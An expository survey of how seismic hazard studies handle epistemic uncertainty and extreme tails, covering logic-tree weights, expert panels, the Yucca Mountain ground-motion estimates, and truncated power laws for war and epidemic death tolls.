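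Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, gave up the idea that the weights must be probabilities of this kind. They illustrated the problem with two boys who own five biased coins. Tim's coins land heads with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, and Tom's with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If a boy and then one of his coins are picked at random before every toss, 54% of the tosses will be heads in the long run. But a hazard tree represents a case where the same coin is tossed every time and nobody knows which coin it is. The long-run share of heads is then 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, depending on the coin.

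They therefore treat the paths as a sample of what a wider group of experts might conclude and fit a smooth distribution to it, a procedure they call ensemble modelling. This matters most for small trees. With 15 paths, they estimate a 13% chance that the true frequency lies outside the range of the paths, because they treat it as a sixteenth draw from the same distribution, with 2 chances in 16 of being the smallest or largest. The tree's percentiles alone would assign no probability to values outside that range.

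Choosing a smooth distribution requires another judgement. Marzocchi and colleagues tried fitting one to 7,200 results from UCERF3 for each of two cities. A single-peaked curve fitted Los Angeles well, but the results for Redding, in northern California, formed two separate clusters. The results can't show how to treat those clusters. An analyst who thinks the models represent expert opinion fairly should keep both peaks, while one who thinks the models happen to cover only two extremes could fill the gap between them.

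### The mean or a percentile

If the weights are probabilities, the mean already accounts for the uncertainty about the models. Musson and others concluded that percentiles have no place in the result and that, in the words of Marzocchi and colleagues, "the mean hazard is the hazard". *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (McGuire, Cornell and Toro, 2005) argued that anyone who needs a single figure for a decision should always use the mean. The mean fits existing safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. For example, an owner deciding whether to strengthen a plant compares the cost with the expected loss, and the expected loss from a given level of damage is proportional to the mean frequency of that damage.

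Abrahamson and Bommer argued against using the mean in the same year. One of their objections, cited by Douglas and colleagues, was that the mean is highly sensitive to the most severe branches in the tree. A low-weight branch can supply most of the mean, as in the four-path example. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, also describe how the mean curve often rises relative to the percentiles as shaking becomes rarer. It lies near the median for fairly frequent shaking but can reach the 84th percentile for very rare shaking. An engineer who designs to the mean therefore applies a different degree of caution at each frequency without choosing to.

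Designing to a fixed percentile avoids the drift. According to Zanetti, analysts who take this approach usually choose the 85th or 90th percentile. But a percentile can be completely unaffected by how severe the worst branches are, as the 95th percentile was in the four-path tree once the last path's weight fell below 0.05. A decision-maker needs an estimate that is sensitive to severe branches if their weights are sound, though that sensitivity is a defect if the weights are careless guesses.

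Marzocchi and colleagues think the mean is as legitimate a single-number summary as the median or the mode, but they object to treating it as the true hazard. Their main concern is testing. Suppose someone tosses one of the five coins 100 times and gets 70 heads. That would be surprising if the chance of heads were the mean, 54%, so a test that used only the mean would reject the tree, even though two of its five coins have exactly the right probability.

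The two sides are partly answering different questions. As with the four-path tree, the probability for a single year is the same whether one unknown path holds every year or a new path is drawn at random each year, but the probabilities over many years differ. A decision about next year can use the mean alone, but a test against decades of records requires the full distribution.

### Models that overlap

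Both interpretations run into difficulty when several models are variations on one idea. Suppose one model gives a yearly probability of 0.001 and another gives 0.0001. With equal weights, the mean is 0.00055. If three more teams then publish small variations on the second model, and all five models get equal weight, the mean falls by almost half, to about 0.00028, without any new evidence about earthquakes.

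Marzocchi and colleagues say that the weights must reflect both confidence in a model and its similarity to the others, because otherwise the combined distribution will be biased. In the example, the analyst could keep half the weight on the first model and divide the other half among the four similar ones.

Five research groups independently developed the five ground-motion models for California, but the models overlap because all the groups used the same database of recordings. Their predictions differ because the groups selected data and built equations differently. Any gap in the shared database affects all five models, so the differences between their predictions can understate the uncertainty. The extra versions that the USGS added partly make up for this.

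Choices at different branching points can also depend on one another. Powers and colleagues warned that their analysis treated the branches as mutually exclusive, although they may not be. They also noted that choosing one slip model for the whole state applies that model's slip rates to every fault. But one model could be better for the San Andreas Fault and another for a fault near Los Angeles.

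### Livermore, EPRI and expert panels

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the power industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory each studied earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. In 1992 the engineer Allin Cornell compared their results. According to Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, the median hazard curves for a given site were broadly similar, but Livermore's percentiles were much wider apart, so its mean hazard was significantly higher.

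The lognormal rule shows how this can happen. Suppose two studies have the same median, 1 in 100,000 a year, but one has a 90% interval that spans a factor of 30 and the other a factor of 1,000. Their means are about 1 in 59,000 and 1 in 11,000. A plant could have to make expensive changes because of the second study, even though both teams agree on the median.

Cornell suggested a temporary remedy for studies with poorly constrained uncertainty, which was to multiply the study's median by a mean-to-median ratio from better-constrained studies. This replaces the study's own estimate of uncertainty with one from other studies. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) provided a more lasting response in 1997, when it published guidelines for how experts should produce the inputs to a hazard study.

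The guidelines define four levels of study, from Level 1, in which a small team works from published information, to Level 4, in which many experts with clearly defined roles follow a highly formal procedure. The first Level 4 study, for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, took four years. The second, for four Swiss nuclear plants, took three years.

Zanetti describes a process in which proponents put forward models and evaluators judge them. One scientist can do both, arguing for one model and evaluating other scientists' models. A technical integrator selects the models from the literature, convenes the panel, and turns its judgements into weights. The integrator is responsible for the final result, while each scientist remains responsible for their own model.

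Under the guidelines, the panel should agree that the combined distribution represents the panel as a group or, more weakly, the wider scientific community. Its members do not have to agree on which model is correct, or even on a probability distribution. The combined distribution is meant to capture the centre, body and range of defensible opinion, meaning the best estimates, the spread around them, and the extremes that experts still find credible.

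This aim can justify unequal weights. The guidelines give the example of a panel of five in which one expert holds an unusual opinion. To represent the wider community, the integrator might give that opinion a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. Suppose four experts put the yearly probability of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. Equal weights, which the 1990 reactor study used, give a mean of about 1 in 4,800. The smaller weight for the fifth expert gives about 1 in 50,000, so the integrator's estimate of how many colleagues share the unusual opinion changes the mean about tenfold.

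Zanetti doubts that such precise weights are justified. Experts often describe the models only in words, which someone else has to translate into numbers. He proposes that experts instead rank ranges of probability by confidence. They might have high confidence that a yearly probability lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, but only medium confidence in a narrower range. Decision makers would use the range with higher confidence when more is at stake. This avoids false precision, but a range does not provide the single expected loss that McGuire and colleagues want for cost-benefit analysis.

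### Thirty studies compared

The disagreement over Livermore's wide percentiles raises the question of whether structured panels produce wider ranges. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas examined thirty studies of individual sites in Europe, North America, Brazil, South Africa and Japan to find out. All but one of the studies were for nuclear sites. Fourteen of the thirty followed the SSHAC guidelines: one at Level 1, three at Level 2, seven at Level 3 and three at Level 4.

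They used four measures of uncertainty, each describing the spread in the level of shaking at a fixed frequency, such as once in 10,000 years.

| Measure | Calculation | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| σhaz | Standard deviation of the logarithm of shaking, from a lognormal fitted to the percentiles | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Unc | 100 × log₁₀ (84th percentile / 16th percentile) | 30 to 50 |
| R | Mean shaking / median shaking | 1.0 to 1.5 |
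| σµ | √(2 ln R / k), where k is the slope of the hazard curve on logarithmic scales | 0.3 to 0.6 |

A σhaz of 0.3 means the 90% interval for shaking spans a factor of about 2.7, and a σhaz of 0.6 means a factor of about 7. These ranges are narrower than those in the reactor studies, but they describe shaking rather than frequency. If k is 2.5, a 10% rise in shaking makes it roughly 25% rarer, so uncertainty about shaking produces a much larger uncertainty about frequency. Multiplying σhaz by k gives the approximate standard deviation of the logarithm of frequency. With a σhaz of 0.45 and a k of 2.5, the 90% interval for frequency spans a factor of about 40.

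The formula for σµ follows from the lognormal rule. If the logarithm of shaking has standard deviation σ, the mean frequency is exp(k²σ²/2) times the median frequency. The logarithm of that ratio is k²σ²/2, and dividing it by k gives the change in log shaking that restores the original frequency, so ln R = kσ²/2.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas expected the uncertainty to grow for rarer shaking, but σhaz stayed about the same from once in 475 years to once in 100,000 years. The frequency of shaking still usually becomes less certain as the shaking gets rarer, because hazard curves usually become steeper. In these studies, the slope k ranged from about 1.5 to 3.5. If σhaz stays at 0.45 while k rises from 1.5 to 3.5, the 90% interval for frequency widens from a factor of 9 to a factor of nearly 180. The mean frequency moves from about the 63rd percentile to the 78th, which helps explain why the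 mean curve drifts upward.

They preferred σhaz to R, which they considered a poor measure because a few extreme branches can strongly affect it. At Hanford, for example, σhaz hardly changed for rarer levels of shaking, while R rose sharply. But that sensitivity is useful to someone who designs to the mean, because a study that reported only σhaz would not show how far its extreme branches had pulled up the mean.

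The SSHAC level made little difference to σhaz. Level 3 studies had a slightly higher average than studies outside the guidelines, and they varied less. Two outliers accounted for much of the extra variation among the studies outside the guidelines. Livermore's 1994 study of the Vogtle plant in Georgia had a σhaz of about 0.9 for peak acceleration and 1.2 for slower shaking, roughly double the average. A 2022 study of the Koeberg plant in South Africa reached 1.2 for fairly frequent shaking. The lowest result, about 0.1, came from a 2005 study of the Krško plant in Slovenia, which also did not follow the guidelines.

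Repeated studies of the same site suggest that a structured process can either widen or narrow the range. At Yucca Mountain, σhaz for slow shaking rose from about 0.2 in a preliminary study to about 0.5 in the Level 4 study that followed. At Koeberg, a Level 2 study two years later narrowed the unusually wide range to one similar to those at other sites. At most sites with more than one study, the later studies had narrower ranges, as expected when a new team can build on earlier data.

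An earlier comparison by Douglas and colleagues had seemed to show that panels widen the range. The Level 4 study of four Swiss nuclear plants had wider ranges at those sites than a Level 2 hazard map of Europe. But a Level 2 study of a planned nuclear waste store in Canada had a range about as wide as those of the Level 3 and Level 4 studies. A study for a nuclear site may examine more alternatives than a map of a continent. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas left out national and regional maps, which may be one reason they found so little effect. They also suggest that nuclear regulators demand similar care from every study, and that teams outside the SSHAC system have borrowed parts of it.

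Geology had a clearer effect, and ranges tended to be wider in stable regions, where earthquakes are rare and data scarce, than in active ones. At several sites, calculating how soft ground changes the shaking narrowed the range for peak acceleration, even though it adds an uncertain step. At Hanford, σhaz was about 0.8 on hard rock and 0.45 at the softer surface. This is probably because soft soil weakens the strongest shaking most, which lowers the upper percentiles and leaves the lower ones almost unchanged.

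Similar ranges at many sites do not prove that the ranges are wide enough, because every team could have left out the same possibility. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas recommend that each study report its total uncertainty, so that analysts can investigate unusual values. They also warn against anchoring, in which a team lets earlier results influence its own too much. If teams adjusted their weights until σhaz fell between 0.3 and 0.6, their results would agree more closely without anyone knowing more about the hazard.

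## The strongest possible earthquake shaking

Every seismic hazard study sets a largest magnitude for each source and a shortest distance from source to site. Neither limits the estimated shaking, because analysts usually describe the spread of values in a ground-motion model with a lognormal distribution, which has no maximum. This makes almost no difference for ordinary buildings, but it led to an estimate of 11 g for a proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada.

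### Medians and standard deviations

A ground-motion model predicts the logarithm of the shaking:

ln(shaking) = ln(median) + ε × σ

The standard deviation of the logarithm is σ, and ε is how many standard deviations a recording lies above or below the median. Strasser, Bommer and Abrahamson (2007), in *Truncation of the distribution of ground-motion residuals*, used an American model with a σ of about 0.6 to 0.7.

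Suppose the only earthquake that matters at a site happens once in 1,000 years, and σ is 0.65. The level of shaking exceeded with a yearly frequency of 1 in a million is then the level that one in 1,000 of these earthquakes exceeds. On a bell curve, this level is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, or about exp(3.09 × 0.65) = 7.5 times the median shaking. For a yearly frequency of 1 in 100 million, it is the level that one in 100,000 of these earthquakes exceeds, which is 4.26 standard deviations above the median, or about 16 times the median shaking. The bell curve has no upper limit, so the calculated shaking keeps increasing as the frequency decreases.

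If the analyst truncates the distribution at 3 standard deviations, the strongest possible shaking is 7.0 times the median, and both of the levels just calculated have a frequency of zero. The table gives the shaking at three frequencies, as a multiple of the median, after the analyst truncates the distribution and rescales the rest.

| Cut | Strongest possible | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 100 million a year |
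|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 2.3 | 7.5 | 16 |
| 4 standard deviations | 13 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 standard deviations | 7.0 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| 2 standard deviations | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Cutting off the distribution of shaking at a maximum hardly affects the estimate at an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, but it can change the estimate more than fourfold at 1 in 100 million. In places with more earthquakes, the cutoff starts to matter at higher annual probabilities because there are more chances of an extreme value each year.

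Published proposals for where to cut off the distribution range from 1 to 4 standard deviations. Strasser and colleagues point out that expressing the cut as a whole number of standard deviations obscures what the analyst is discarding. A cut at 2 excludes the shaking that one earthquake in 44 would produce. Engineers who design for a single "worst-case" earthquake often use the 84th percentile of its shaking, which is equivalent to a cut at 1. About one such earthquake in six would produce stronger shaking.

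A cut at three standard deviations also allows stronger shaking in some models than in others. The limit is 4.5 times the median if σ is 0.5, but 8.2 times if σ is 0.7. A model that fits the recordings less closely therefore has a higher limit, for no physical reason.

### Eleven g at Yucca Mountain

The waste store at Yucca Mountain would have had to isolate its contents for at least 10,000 years. Federal rules allowed its safety assessment to leave out events with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in that time, or 1 in 100 million a year. Analysts therefore extended the site's 1998 hazard study down to that frequency. The experts in that study had used unbounded lognormal distributions. *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) gives the results for solid rock at the depth of the store, including peak velocity, the highest speed the ground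 reaches.

| Yearly frequency | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 g | 13 m/s |

By comparison, a search of more than 100,000 recordings from around the world found only one with an acceleration above 2 g, and the highest velocity was 3.2 m/s. The search left out a Japanese station that recorded a vertical acceleration of 4 g in 2008. Most qualified seismologists considered the upper values in the table physically impossible.

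Shaking that occurs once in 100 million years can be estimated for a mountain only about 13 million years old because large earthquakes on the nearest faults happen only once in 50,000 to 100,000 years. One in 10 or 20 of these earthquakes exceeds the once-in-a-million-years level of shaking, and even the 1-in-100-million level is only about 3 standard deviations above the median for such an earthquake. Using newer ground-motion models, Hanks and colleagues put that level at 1.2 to 1.3 m/s inside the mountain. This figure leaves out the uncertainty about which model is right, so it is comparable only with the median curve of the 1998 study, which was also higher.

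The missing cut was thus only part of the problem. Hanks and colleagues also blame differences between the medians of the 1998 models and the large σ values in some of them. Suppose a logic tree gives equal weight to a σ of 0.65 and a σ of 0.85, with the same median. In the earlier example, shaking 16 times the median has a yearly frequency of 1 in 100 million on the first branch and 1 in 1.8 million on the second. The second branch contributes 98% of the mean frequency, so the result depends almost entirely on the weight given to the model with the wider spread.

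### Limits set by the strength of rock

Rock can transmit only so much force before it breaks or crushes. To find this limit at Yucca Mountain, the geophysicist D. J. Andrews and colleagues simulated an earthquake that released almost all the stress stored on the nearest major fault. In the simulation, the fault slipped 15 metres at the surface, more than twice as far as in any known earthquake on a fault of this type.

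When the rock could only flex, the velocity inside the mountain peaked at 4.3 m/s horizontally and 5.8 m/s vertically. When it could also yield, the peaks fell to 3.6 and 4.3 m/s. The mean curve of the 1998 study passes 3.6 m/s at a yearly frequency of about 1 in 3 million, so below that frequency it gives shaking that the rock could not transmit. The median curve stays under 3.6 m/s down to a yearly frequency of 1 in 100 million.

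A physical limit has the advantage of being the same for every ground-motion model, whatever its σ, but it is still an estimate. More extreme assumptions about friction on the fault would raise the velocities by a third, while three-dimensional simulations of a simplified version gave velocities about 40% lower than two-dimensional ones. Hanks and colleagues say the uncertainty in the limits is hard to estimate.

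### Shaking that left no trace

The rock around the planned store formed 12.8 million years ago and contains many gas cavities, which weaken it. Strong shaking would have opened long fractures between the cavities, but geologists found none in the tunnels. The project's contractor, Bechtel SAIC, used the absence of these fractures to set an upper bound on ground velocity in *Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2005). Engineers crushed large rock samples to see how much deformation would cause such fractures, then calculated what ground velocity would produce that deformation.

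The answer depended on how the rock responds to shaking, so the company did not choose a single bound. It calculated eight probability distributions for the bound. Four ran from about 1 to 2.5 m/s and four from about 2 to 5 m/s. For each one, it applied the rule

bounded frequency of exceeding x = (probability that the bound is above x) × (unbounded frequency of exceeding x)

and then averaged the eight resulting curves with equal weights. This treats the bound like any other uncertain quantity in a logic tree. At 3 m/s, the four lower distributions give a frequency of zero and the four higher ones keep about three-quarters of the original, so the average is about 38% of the unbounded frequency. At 4 m/s it is about 10%, and above 5 m/s it is zero. The curve falls away gradually, whereas a single bound would end it abruptly at a point nobody can locate exactly.

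The intact cavities show that such shaking has not happened, which is better evidence that it is rare than that it is impossible. Bechtel SAIC acknowledged that it could not prove the frequency was below 1 in 100 million a year. It argued that extreme shaking had had many opportunities to occur, because the nearest large fault had produced tens to hundreds of large earthquakes since the rock formed. At the company's figure of one every 35,000 to 180,000 years, there would have been about 70 to 370. Even with 370 earthquakes, if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing such shaking, there would be about a 69% chance that none did.

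Hanks and colleagues used the same evidence to test the frequencies directly. For the weaker of two assumed rock strengths, the 1998 mean curve implies a 4.5 in a million chance each year of damaging the cavities, or about 54 damaging events in 12 million years. For the cavities to have even a 5% chance of surviving, the expected number could be no more than about 3. The mean curve is therefore at least 18 times too high for shaking of around 1.7 m/s. For the stronger rock, it is 2.7 times too high at around 2.8 m/s.

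They applied this test to boulders on the mountain's western cliffs that are balanced so precariously that much weaker shaking would topple them. One boulder, nicknamed Matt Cubed, has probably been precarious for 50,000 to 70,000 years. Its survival implies that the mean curve is 21 to 30 times too high for shaking of only 0.13 m/s. No reasonable truncation would affect shaking that weak, so truncation alone could not have corrected the study. The argument is weakest on how long the boulders have been precarious. Their desert varnish proves only that they have kept their present shape for about 15,000 years. If they became precarious that recently, they don't contradict the mean curve.

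Underground nuclear tests provide a comparison for the strongest earthquake shaking. Tests about 50 kilometres from Yucca Mountain produced accelerations of 5 to 10 g close to the explosions and shattered nearby cliffs into fields of huge boulders. The slopes of Yucca Mountain have far fewer boulders, and some of those have lain there for hundreds of thousands of years.

### What the recordings show about a cut

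Hazard analysts have often cut off the distribution of shaking at 2 or 3 standard deviations, which requires no study of the local rock. If the distribution ended there, recordings should show it. Strasser and colleagues examined the residuals, the differences between recorded shaking and a model's median on a logarithmic scale. For the American model, which was fitted to 2,791 recordings, the residuals for peak acceleration followed a bell curve closely out to about 2.5 standard deviations and departed from it slightly beyond that.

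The slight departure is poor evidence of a limit, because a sample of that size has very few recordings in the tail. A perfect bell curve would put about 63 of the 2,791 recordings above 2 standard deviations and only about 4 above 3 standard deviations. Testing the curve at 4.3 standard deviations, the level needed in the worked example, would take at least 100,000 comparable recordings.

The recordings rule out cutting the distribution off at a low number of standard deviations. Data sets behind recent models routinely include residuals of 3 or 4 standard deviations, and one with about 3,000 recordings has a residual of 4.9. Strasser and colleagues checked whether analysts could dismiss such recordings as special cases. They selected 105 recordings from 24 earthquakes, each at least 2.5 standard deviations above the median for some period of vibration. Even for well-documented earthquakes,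 they could not reliably link the high values to particular physical causes.

Another possible defence of a low cut is that large residuals come mostly from weak shaking, where a small absolute difference can be a large multiple. In one European data set, most of the 15 largest residuals came from earthquakes too small or too distant to cause damage. But a few came from potentially damaging shaking, and there may be so few only because recordings of strong shaking are rare.

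Some evidence points to a shorter tail. *Bounds on the distribution of amplitudes in ground motion prediction models* analysed very large sets of Japanese recordings and found that, for some periods of vibration, the upper tail began to thin at about 2.5 to 3 standard deviations. A thinner tail would justify lower frequencies for extreme shaking, but not a frequency of zero, because some recordings still lie beyond those points. Other researchers fitted a lognormal distribution with an adjustable upper limit and generally got a limit of about 6 standard deviations, far beyond what the data could confirm.

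Hanks and colleagues likewise found no basis for truncating the distribution of peak velocities at any point up to at least 3 standard deviations. They reject truncation at any fixed number of standard deviations and accept it only at a physical limit. Strasser and colleagues are less hopeful about finding such a limit. Because estimates of it are so uncertain, they expect the choice of where to truncate to remain a matter of judgement for the foreseeable future.

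### The largest magnitude

The Gutenberg–Richter formula also needs an upper limit, because without one it predicts earthquakes larger than any fault could produce. Holschneider and colleagues (2014) write the truncated version as

p(m) = βe^(−βm) / (e^(−βm₀) − e^(−βM))

for magnitudes m between m₀, the smallest one counted, and M, the largest possible. The constant β is b multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10.

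A catalogue of past earthquakes contains little information about M. Suppose a region has had 100 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, the largest was 7.0, and b is 1. If the true maximum is 7.5, the chance that none of the 100 would exceed 7.0 is 50%. The chance is 37% if the maximum is 9 or if there is no maximum. A 95% upper confidence limit would be the value of M at which this chance falls to 5%, but it never falls that far, so no such limit exists. Even a distribution with no maximum could be rejected only if the region had about 300 earthquakes with none above 7.0.

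Geist and Parsons (2014), in *Undersampling power-law size distributions*, found the same problem in records of tsunamis and floods as well as earthquakes. They generated artificial catalogues from a power law with no upper limit. Some contained so few large events that a limit seemed to exist, but only because the catalogues were short. In the real records, they could estimate the size above which events become much rarer than a power law predicts. They could not determine an upper confidence bound for that size, and the estimate often changed over time.

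Geist and Parsons therefore recommend using theoretical limits on the size of the source. Fault length limits the size of an earthquake, because a short fault cannot produce a very large rupture. At Yucca Mountain, where the longest nearby ruptures were under 30 kilometres, the 1998 study put the largest magnitude between 6.6 and 7.0.

Analysts can rarely get an exact value from geology, so they put several in the logic tree. Suppose a hypothetical source has a b-value of 1, produces one earthquake of magnitude 5 or more every ten years, and is given the three branches that California's tree uses for earthquakes away from the mapped faults.

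| Maximum magnitude | Weight | Yearly frequency of 7.5 or more | Yearly frequency of 7.7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.6 | 0.8 | 1 in 15,000 | 0 |
| 7.9 | 0.1 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Weighted mean | | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

An analyst who used only the central value would get almost the same frequency for magnitude 7.5, but zero for 7.7. With three branches, the whole frequency for 7.7 comes from one branch with a tenth of the weight, so doubling that weight would double the frequency. Above 7.9 the frequency is zero whatever the weights, so choosing the highest branch still truncates the distribution.

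## Deaths in wars and epidemics under different upper bounds

A war or an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, whereas seismologists disagree about how large an earthquake can get. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), the median war between states since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million. Researchers often describe the distribution of deaths with a power law, and several fits to wars and epidemics have given a tail index below 1. With an index that small, the mean is infinite unless the analyst ends the tail. Knowing the population limit does little to settle the estimate, because it still depends heavily on where and how the tail ends.

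### A power law with an upper bound

The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. If L is the smallest toll that counts and α is the tail index, the probability of a toll above x is

P(X > x) = (L/x)^α.

Truncating the distribution at an upper bound H gives the form that Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska (2006), in *Parameter Estimation for the Truncated Pareto Distribution*, use:

P(X > x) = L^α × (x^(−α) − H^(−α)) / (1 − (L/H)^α).

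The subtraction brings the probability down to zero at H, and the division rescales the rest. Unless α is exactly 1, the mean is

mean = αL/(1 − α) × ((H/L)^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − (L/H)^α).

Clark (2013), in *A Note on the Upper-Truncated Pareto Distribution*, points out that at an index of 0.5 the mean is √(L × H), the square root of the product of the minimum, L, and the upper bound, H. The table assumes this index and a minimum of 1,000 deaths for an event to enter the record. It compares a bound of 8 billion, about the world's population, with one of 80 million, slightly more than the toll of the Second World War.

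| Upper bound | Median | 95th percentile | Mean | Share of the mean from above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3,997 | 395,000 | 2.8 million | 99% |
| 80 million | 3,972 | 351,000 | 280,000 | 94% |

Lowering the upper bound cuts the mean by a factor of ten, but the median by less than 1% and the 95th percentile by 11%. With the higher bound, the mean is seven times the 95th percentile. Half of that mean comes from the roughly 1 in 2,800 events that kill more than 2 billion people. Two analysts could therefore publish nearly the same median and 90% interval while their estimates of expected deaths differ by a factor of ten.

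The bound matters much less when the tail is lighter. In an insurance example with a minimum loss of 1 million, Clark raised the bound from 10 million to 1 billion. The mean became almost five times as large with a tail index of 0.75, but rose only 11% with an index of 1.95.

### Estimating the tail index

Analysts usually estimate the index with the Hill estimator. They pick a threshold, divide every toll above it by the threshold, and average the natural logarithms of the results. The index is 1 divided by that average. For tolls of 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million and a threshold of 1,000, the logarithms are 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9, so the average is 4.6 and the index is about 0.22. The standard error is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of events. A high threshold leaves few events to average, while a low one includes events that may not follow the power law.

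The Hill estimator assumes that the tail has no upper bound. If there is a bound, values near it are rarer than an unbounded power law predicts, so the estimator makes the tail look lighter than it is. Aban and her colleagues derived a version that allows for a bound and always gives a lower index, meaning a heavier tail. For daily changes in Amazon's share price, the Hill estimate was 2.34 and theirs was 1.68.

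The index and the bound therefore have to be chosen together, as Clark's data on earthquake deaths show. Between 1900 and 2011, 21 earthquakes killed at least 20,000 people each, and the worst killed 316,000. With no upper bound, the estimated index is 0.90. Clark also chose a bound and an index to match the average and the largest of the recorded tolls on a logarithmic scale, which gave a bound of 437,000 deaths and an index of 0.57. The resulting mean is about 89,000. If the bound is raised to 8 billion and the index is estimated again, the index returns to 0.90 and the mean rises to about 470,000. If the index is instead kept at 0.57, the mean rises to 6.7 million.

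The bound of 437,000 is only 38% above the worst toll in a 112-year record. If tolls followed a power law with no upper limit, there would still be a 17% chance that the largest toll in the record would be no higher than the one observed, so the data do not show that any bound exists. Geist and Parsons found the same problem in records of tsunamis and floods.

### Different ways to end the tail

Instead of truncating the tail, which ends it sharply, an analyst can taper it by multiplying the probability density by e^(−x/θ). The tail then follows the power law for tolls well below the scale θ and falls faster and faster as tolls approach and pass θ. An analyst can also cap the tail by counting any toll above the bound as equal to the bound.

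Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, give an example where a cap makes sense. A loss of $10 billion ruins a bank worth $10 billion as completely as a loss of $15 billion would. They also proposed a method that converts the bounded quantity into an unbounded one and back.

1. The analyst chooses a minimum L and a bound H and replaces each recorded toll Y with Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)). This hardly changes tolls far below the bound. If H is 7.7 billion, the 137.5 million deaths of the Black Death become 138.7 million. As Y approaches H, Z grows without limit.
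2. The analyst fits an unlimited power-law tail to the values of Z above a threshold. An infinite mean is no contradiction at this stage, because Z is not a number of deaths.
3. The formula Y = H − (H − L) × e^(−(Z − L)/H) turns every Z back into a possible toll. If H is 8 billion, a Z of 8 billion becomes 5.1 billion deaths, and a Z of 80 billion becomes the death of all but about 360,000 people.
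4. The analyst averages Y over the fitted distribution. Cirillo and Taleb call the result the shadow mean, because it is not visible in the data.

If μ and σ are the starting point and scale of the fitted tail, and k = ασ/H, the shadow mean is

μ + (H − μ) × e^k × k^α × Γ(1 − α, k),

where Γ is the incomplete gamma function, which statistical software can calculate. In *Smooth transformation of pseudo-power laws*, a short note on the method, Taleb recalls discussing such distributions with the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. Both expected that a mean which was infinite without a bound would move to the bound once there was one. It turned out to be far lower. In the worked case it is 5.0 million, less than a thousandth of the bound.

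The next table applies each ending to the worked case, again with a minimum of 1,000 deaths and an index of 0.5.

| How the tail ends | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Taper with a scale of 800 million | 372,000 | 0.8 million |
| Taper with a scale of 8 billion | 391,000 | 2.5 million |
| Sharp cut at 8 billion | 395,000 | 2.8 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, bound of 8 billion | 400,000 | 5.0 million |
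| Cap at 8 billion | 400,000 | 5.7 million |

The 95th percentiles differ by less than 8%, but the highest mean is seven times the lowest. Even among the three methods that share a strict bound of 8 billion, the highest mean is twice the lowest.

Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, which they describe as smooth, gives a higher mean than simple truncation, which cuts the distribution off sharply at the bound. Corral (2024) explains why in *Moments of undersampled distributions*. An unlimited power law assigns some probability to tolls above the world's population. Truncation spreads that probability over all the possible tolls, whereas the transformation moves most of it into the range just below the bound. In the worked case, the chance that an event kills more than 7.9 billion people is 1 in 450,000 with truncation and 1 in 5,900 with the transformation.

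Corral sees no reason to give such a high probability to epidemics that kill almost everyone. In a simple model of contagion, the size of an epidemic grows much more slowly than the population it could reach, so the world's population is a poor upper bound and the tail should taper off well below it. This is a good argument against applying the bank example to epidemics, because a trader can easily lose more than the bank is worth, while an epidemic may run out of people to infect long before it has reached everyone. Corral could not estimate the scale of the taper because that would require data on where the victims of each epidemic lived.

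### Wars over two thousand years

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the transformation to 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They scaled every death toll to the world's population in 2015. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people when the world had about 240 million, so it counts as roughly 390 million deaths. Historians' estimates of the rebellion's unscaled toll range from 8 million to 36 million.

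The fitted tail index was about 0.63. Errors in individual tolls hardly affected it, because multiplying a toll by two or three makes little difference on a logarithmic scale. Above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice the average of the recorded tolls.

When Cirillo and Taleb raised the bound from 7.2 billion to 9 billion, the shadow mean increased by 9%, and they concluded that the bound makes no real difference as long as its order of magnitude is right. That conclusion is reasonable for a bound based on the number of people alive. But with a tail index of 0.63, the mean grows roughly as the bound to the power 0.37, so an analyst who thought that no war could kill more than a tenth of humanity would get a mean less than half as large. Cirillo and Taleb also used the same transformation for both bounds, so their test does not measure how much the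 result depends on the tail's shape near the bound.

They used the same data to dispute the idea that war has declined since 1945. Without adjusting for population, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one are weak evidence of a change. Because very large wars are rare, it is hard to detect a trend or estimate a mean.

### Seventy-two epidemics

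*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applies the same method to 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the average 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for almost two-fifths of these deaths.

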